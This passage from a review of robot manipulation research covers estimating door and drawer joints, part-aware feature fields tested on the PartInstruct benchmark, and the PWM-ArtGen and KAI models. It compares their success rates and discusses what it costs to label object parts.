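where × is the cross product. For a drawer, ω is zero. Using one formula for all joints means the robot doesn't have to commit to "hinge" or "slide" before it has any evidence.

The robot gathers evidence in three ways.

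1. Before contact, a network predicts from a point cloud how each point on the door would move if the door opened slightly, and how uncertain each prediction is.
2. If the robot pulls and the door stays still, a sensor in its wrist measures the reaction force F. The true direction of motion must be at right angles to F.
3. Once the door starts to move, the joints of the robot's arm record the path of the gripper.

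A program then finds the joint that best fits all the evidence, giving more weight to the more certain measurements.

The robot needed force measurements to open the sliding door. The network predicted a drawer, so the robot pulled straight back. The door did not move, so there was no path to learn from, and an earlier version of the method could not continue. In the new version, the measured force rules out pulling backwards, which leaves only movements in the plane of the door. The program chooses the most likely one, and when the robot tries it, the door begins to slide. When the robot mistook a hinged door for a drawer, it needed no force measurement, because the door moved a little and its curved path revealed the hinge.

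Very little movement is needed to estimate the direction in which a part moves. Buchanan and colleagues attached a robot's arm to the lid of a box and moved it by hand. They scored the estimated direction from 0 (at right angles to the true direction) to 1 (the same as the true direction). The average score was 0.90 after half a degree of rotation and 0.97 after one degree.

When a person clicked on the grasping point, the robot opened the cabinet's doors in 15 of 20 attempts. In four of the five failures, the gripper slipped. The program assumes a firm grip, so it can't tell a gripper sliding off a handle from a door opening. An arm that gives way too easily may also fail to overcome the friction in a joint, while one that is too stiff could break the door if the estimate is wrong. The method handles one joint at a time, so the robot would have to treat a drawer inside a cupboard as two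 separate problems.

### PartInstruct and a part-aware feature field

Opening a door is simple because the robot grasps the handle and follows the joint, but in other tasks it must work out which part to use. *PartInstruct* (Yin, Han and colleagues, 2025) is a simulated benchmark for such tasks, with 513 objects in 14 categories, 4,653 part labels and 1,302 tasks. In one, the robot must lift a bottle and turn it so that its cap faces forward. It must not hold the bottle by the cap, though the instruction doesn't mention this. Parts also vary within a category. Some bottles have a body, a neck and a closure, and others have a body, a handle and a mouth, so knowing that an object is a bottle doesn't tell the robot whether it has a handle.

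The benchmark provides 10,000 training demonstrations, each with a list of steps. In the tests, a policy receives only the overall instruction. Each of the five test sets has a different kind of novelty.

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Part-Aware Dense 3D Feature Field for Generalizable Articulated Object Manipulation*, approach the benchmark by giving the policy features that distinguish parts. Their network assigns a vector to every point of an object's point cloud, so a thin handle does not disappear into a larger image patch. It starts from a network pretrained on 140,000 unlabelled point clouds and is trained further on labelled parts with two losses. One pulls together the vectors of points on the same part and pushes apart those of points on different parts. The other moves each point's vector towards a language encoder's vector for the name of its part, such as "handle".

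These features then stay fixed, and a diffusion policy learns from the demonstrations to turn them into movements. It starts with random numbers and refines them in steps into a short sequence of actions. The table compares its success rates with those of two policies that have no part labels. DP3 uses only the point cloud, and GenDP adds features from the image network DINOv2.

| What is new in the test | DP3 | GenDP | Part-aware features |
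|---|---|---|---|
| Positions and rotations of objects | 23.2% | 24.3% | 36.8% |
| Objects of a known category | 23.2% | 23.4% | 34.3% |
| Combinations of parts and tasks | 18.2% | 24.5% | 32.5% |
| Types of task | 7.7% | 10.0% | 13.8% |
| Categories of object | 6.7% | 14.6% | 26.7% |

With part-aware features, success fell from 36.8% in the easiest test to 13.8% in the hardest, which used new types of task rather than new categories of object. For example, a policy that learned to lift a bucket, rotate it and then move it may now have to move it before turning its handle to the back, and part-aware features don't specify the order of the steps.

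The policy with part-aware features scored 73% as high on new categories as on new positions, compared with 60% for GenDP and 29% for DP3. One would expect this if knowledge of handles and lids carries over between kinds of object. However, the feature network's training data include PartNet-Mobility, the source of PartInstruct's objects, so some test objects may not have been entirely new to it.

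Chen and colleagues also tested real objects, with 30 demonstrations for each of eight tasks such as opening a microwave or putting a lid on a kettle. With unseen objects, their policy succeeded in 43 of 80 trials (54%), compared with 28 for GenDP and 21 for DP3. Their text gives 58.75%, which doesn't match the counts in their table. With familiar objects, the policy succeeded in 50 trials, only seven more than with unseen ones.

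Training on parts accounts for most of the gain. In a separate simulated test of putting an item in a drawer, DP3 succeeded in 37% of trials. Adding the pretrained network without part training raised this to 39%, while the full method reached 62%.

### PWM-ArtGen

Unlike the part-aware policy, *PWM-ArtGen* (Zheng and Wu, 2026) predicts what will happen to an object but does not control a robot. Its "part world model" takes an image of a closed object and one of its parts, and jointly generates an image of the object with that part open and a description of the joint. The description gives the joint's type, axis and range, as well as boxes around the part and the object's base.

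The system turns a photograph into a movable three-dimensional object in four steps.

1. The segmentation model SAM divides the image into regions, and the language model GPT-4o decides which regions are doors, drawers or the base.
2. The part world model predicts the opened image and the joint for each part separately.
3. A program places all the parts relative to a shared base.
4. Another program finds matching shapes in a database.

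Working part by part means that the model needs no fixed maximum number of parts. A cabinet with twelve drawers is twelve separate predictions.

Predicting the image helps the model predict the joint. Zheng and Wu tested this on 135 realistic objects that were not in the training data, each scaled to fit in a cube with sides of 2. Given the correct list of parts, a version that predicted only joints placed the centres of the opened parts with an average error of 0.188. Predicting the image as well lowered the error to 0.120, and the full method reached 0.114. An earlier method, SINGAPO, had an error of 0.197, although its training set was about six times larger.

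Most of this lead disappeared when the system had to find the parts itself. Its error rose to 0.188, compared with 0.202 for SINGAPO. GPT-4o produced the correct list of parts for only 39% of these objects. A current model would probably do better. As with GAPartNet, recognizing the parts was a bigger obstacle than predicting how they move.

PWM-ArtGen's predictions represent only one action, "open this part", with no gripper, force or direction of pull, so an agent can't use the model to compare two ways of pulling a door. An agent could make that comparison with the assembled object in a physics simulator, but Zheng and Wu did not test the object with a robot.

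### KAI

The network in *KAI* (Li, Zhaxizhuoma and colleagues, 2026) first predicts where a few points on the moving part will go over the next several steps. A second stage then generates the robot's actions from those predictions and the camera images.

Additional losses make the predicted points obey the rules of a joint. The distances between the points must stay constant, because the part is rigid. If the part slides, all the points must move by the same amount. If it turns, points on the axis must stay still, and the others must not move along the axis. The network therefore doesn't have to learn these rules from demonstrations.

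Li and colleagues trained policies to open and close simulated drawers, doors and laptops, using 800 demonstrations per task. They tested the policies with new positions, backgrounds and lighting.

| Version | Average success on six tasks |
|---|---|
| No prediction, actions only | 44.1% |
| Predicts the part's motion | 75.0% |
| Predicts the part's motion, with joint rules | 82.9% |
| As above, also trained on videos of people | 84.6% |

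Most of the improvement comes from predicting how the part moves. Predicting future depth images instead did not help. On the three tasks where Li and colleagues tried it, the depth-prediction version succeeded in 49.6% of trials on average, compared with 50.2% for the version without prediction and 93.1% for the version with joint rules.

KAI predicts how a part should move if the task goes well, then chooses an action to match. Because the prediction does not take the action as input, a planner could not use KAI as a world model. For example, KAI cannot predict what would happen if the agent pulled the door to the left.

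KAI's success rate still drops sharply on laptops with new shapes. In the main experiment, it closed the laptop every time. When Li and colleagues trained it on 32 laptops and tested it on eight others, it succeeded in 38.0% of trials. Seer, a policy that predicts future images and has no explicit model of joints, succeeded in 18.2%. In the real world, after training on one laptop, KAI closed a different one in 67% of trials, compared with 47% for both Seer and DP3.

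### Policies without parts and the cost of labels

In all of these tests on unseen objects, the policy with explicit parts or joints beat the best policy without them by between 11 and 20 percentage points. KAI's lead over Seer shrank with more training data, from 22 points with 100 demonstrations per task (42.4% against 20.2%) to under 10 points with 800. Seer was better at opening doors, with a success rate of 67.2% against KAI's 54.5%, which rose to 66.0% when KAI was also trained on videos of people.

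This pattern suggests that a policy can learn much of what the joint rules supply if it sees enough examples. The world models that opened real drawers without a part tree, after training on about 130 hours of robot recordings, fit this explanation. The comparisons also leave out the largest general robot policies, such as π0 and OpenVLA, which have trained on far more robot data and may have learned how doors and drawers work without any labels. The evidence therefore supports explicit parts for robots with few demonstrations, but does not show whether they help the largest policies.

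Success rates also don't show where a policy fails. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) criticizes research on fine manipulation for relying on them, because a failure can come from misunderstanding the instruction, misperceiving the part or moving badly. Li and colleagues isolate one of these causes by recording whether the real robot reached the right contact point. In uncluttered scenes, KAI reached it in 80% of trials and completed the task in 67%, while Seer reached it in 64% and completed the task in 38%. KAI found the part more often and also failed less often after reaching it, which is where knowledge of the joint should matter.

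Part labels take a lot of time to produce. Geng and colleagues spent 15 minutes on each of more than 100 objects with faulty shapes, five minutes on each of more than 1,000 parts that needed merging, and over 200 hours aligning the parts' poses. The total is more than 300 hours, not counting the time to name the parts. If a person needs two minutes to record a robot demonstration, the same time would produce about 9,000 demonstrations, enough for 90 tasks at the 100 per task that Li and colleagues used with their real robot. Demonstrations are a better use of that time for a robot that will only ever open the same few drawers. Labels make more sense for a robot that has to handle many kinds of object, because a label for a hinged door is useful for every appliance that has one.

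The later methods need fewer new labels. KAI learns from boxes around moving parts, which existing videos of people handling objects include. PWM-ArtGen can learn from pairs of closed and open images without joint labels, because training can replace the missing joint description with random noise. The benefit is modest so far. Adding 19,700 such pairs reduced the model's errors in placement and shape by 2% to 9%. Zheng and Wu also made those pairs by editing renderings of objects that already had labels.

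Part labels don't help with parts outside the chosen classes. GAPartNet's nine classes suit furniture and appliances, where nearly every moving part turns or slides. A robot that knew these classes could recognize a watering can's handle and lift the can by it. But none of the classes is a spout, so the robot would not know that tilting the can pours out the water.
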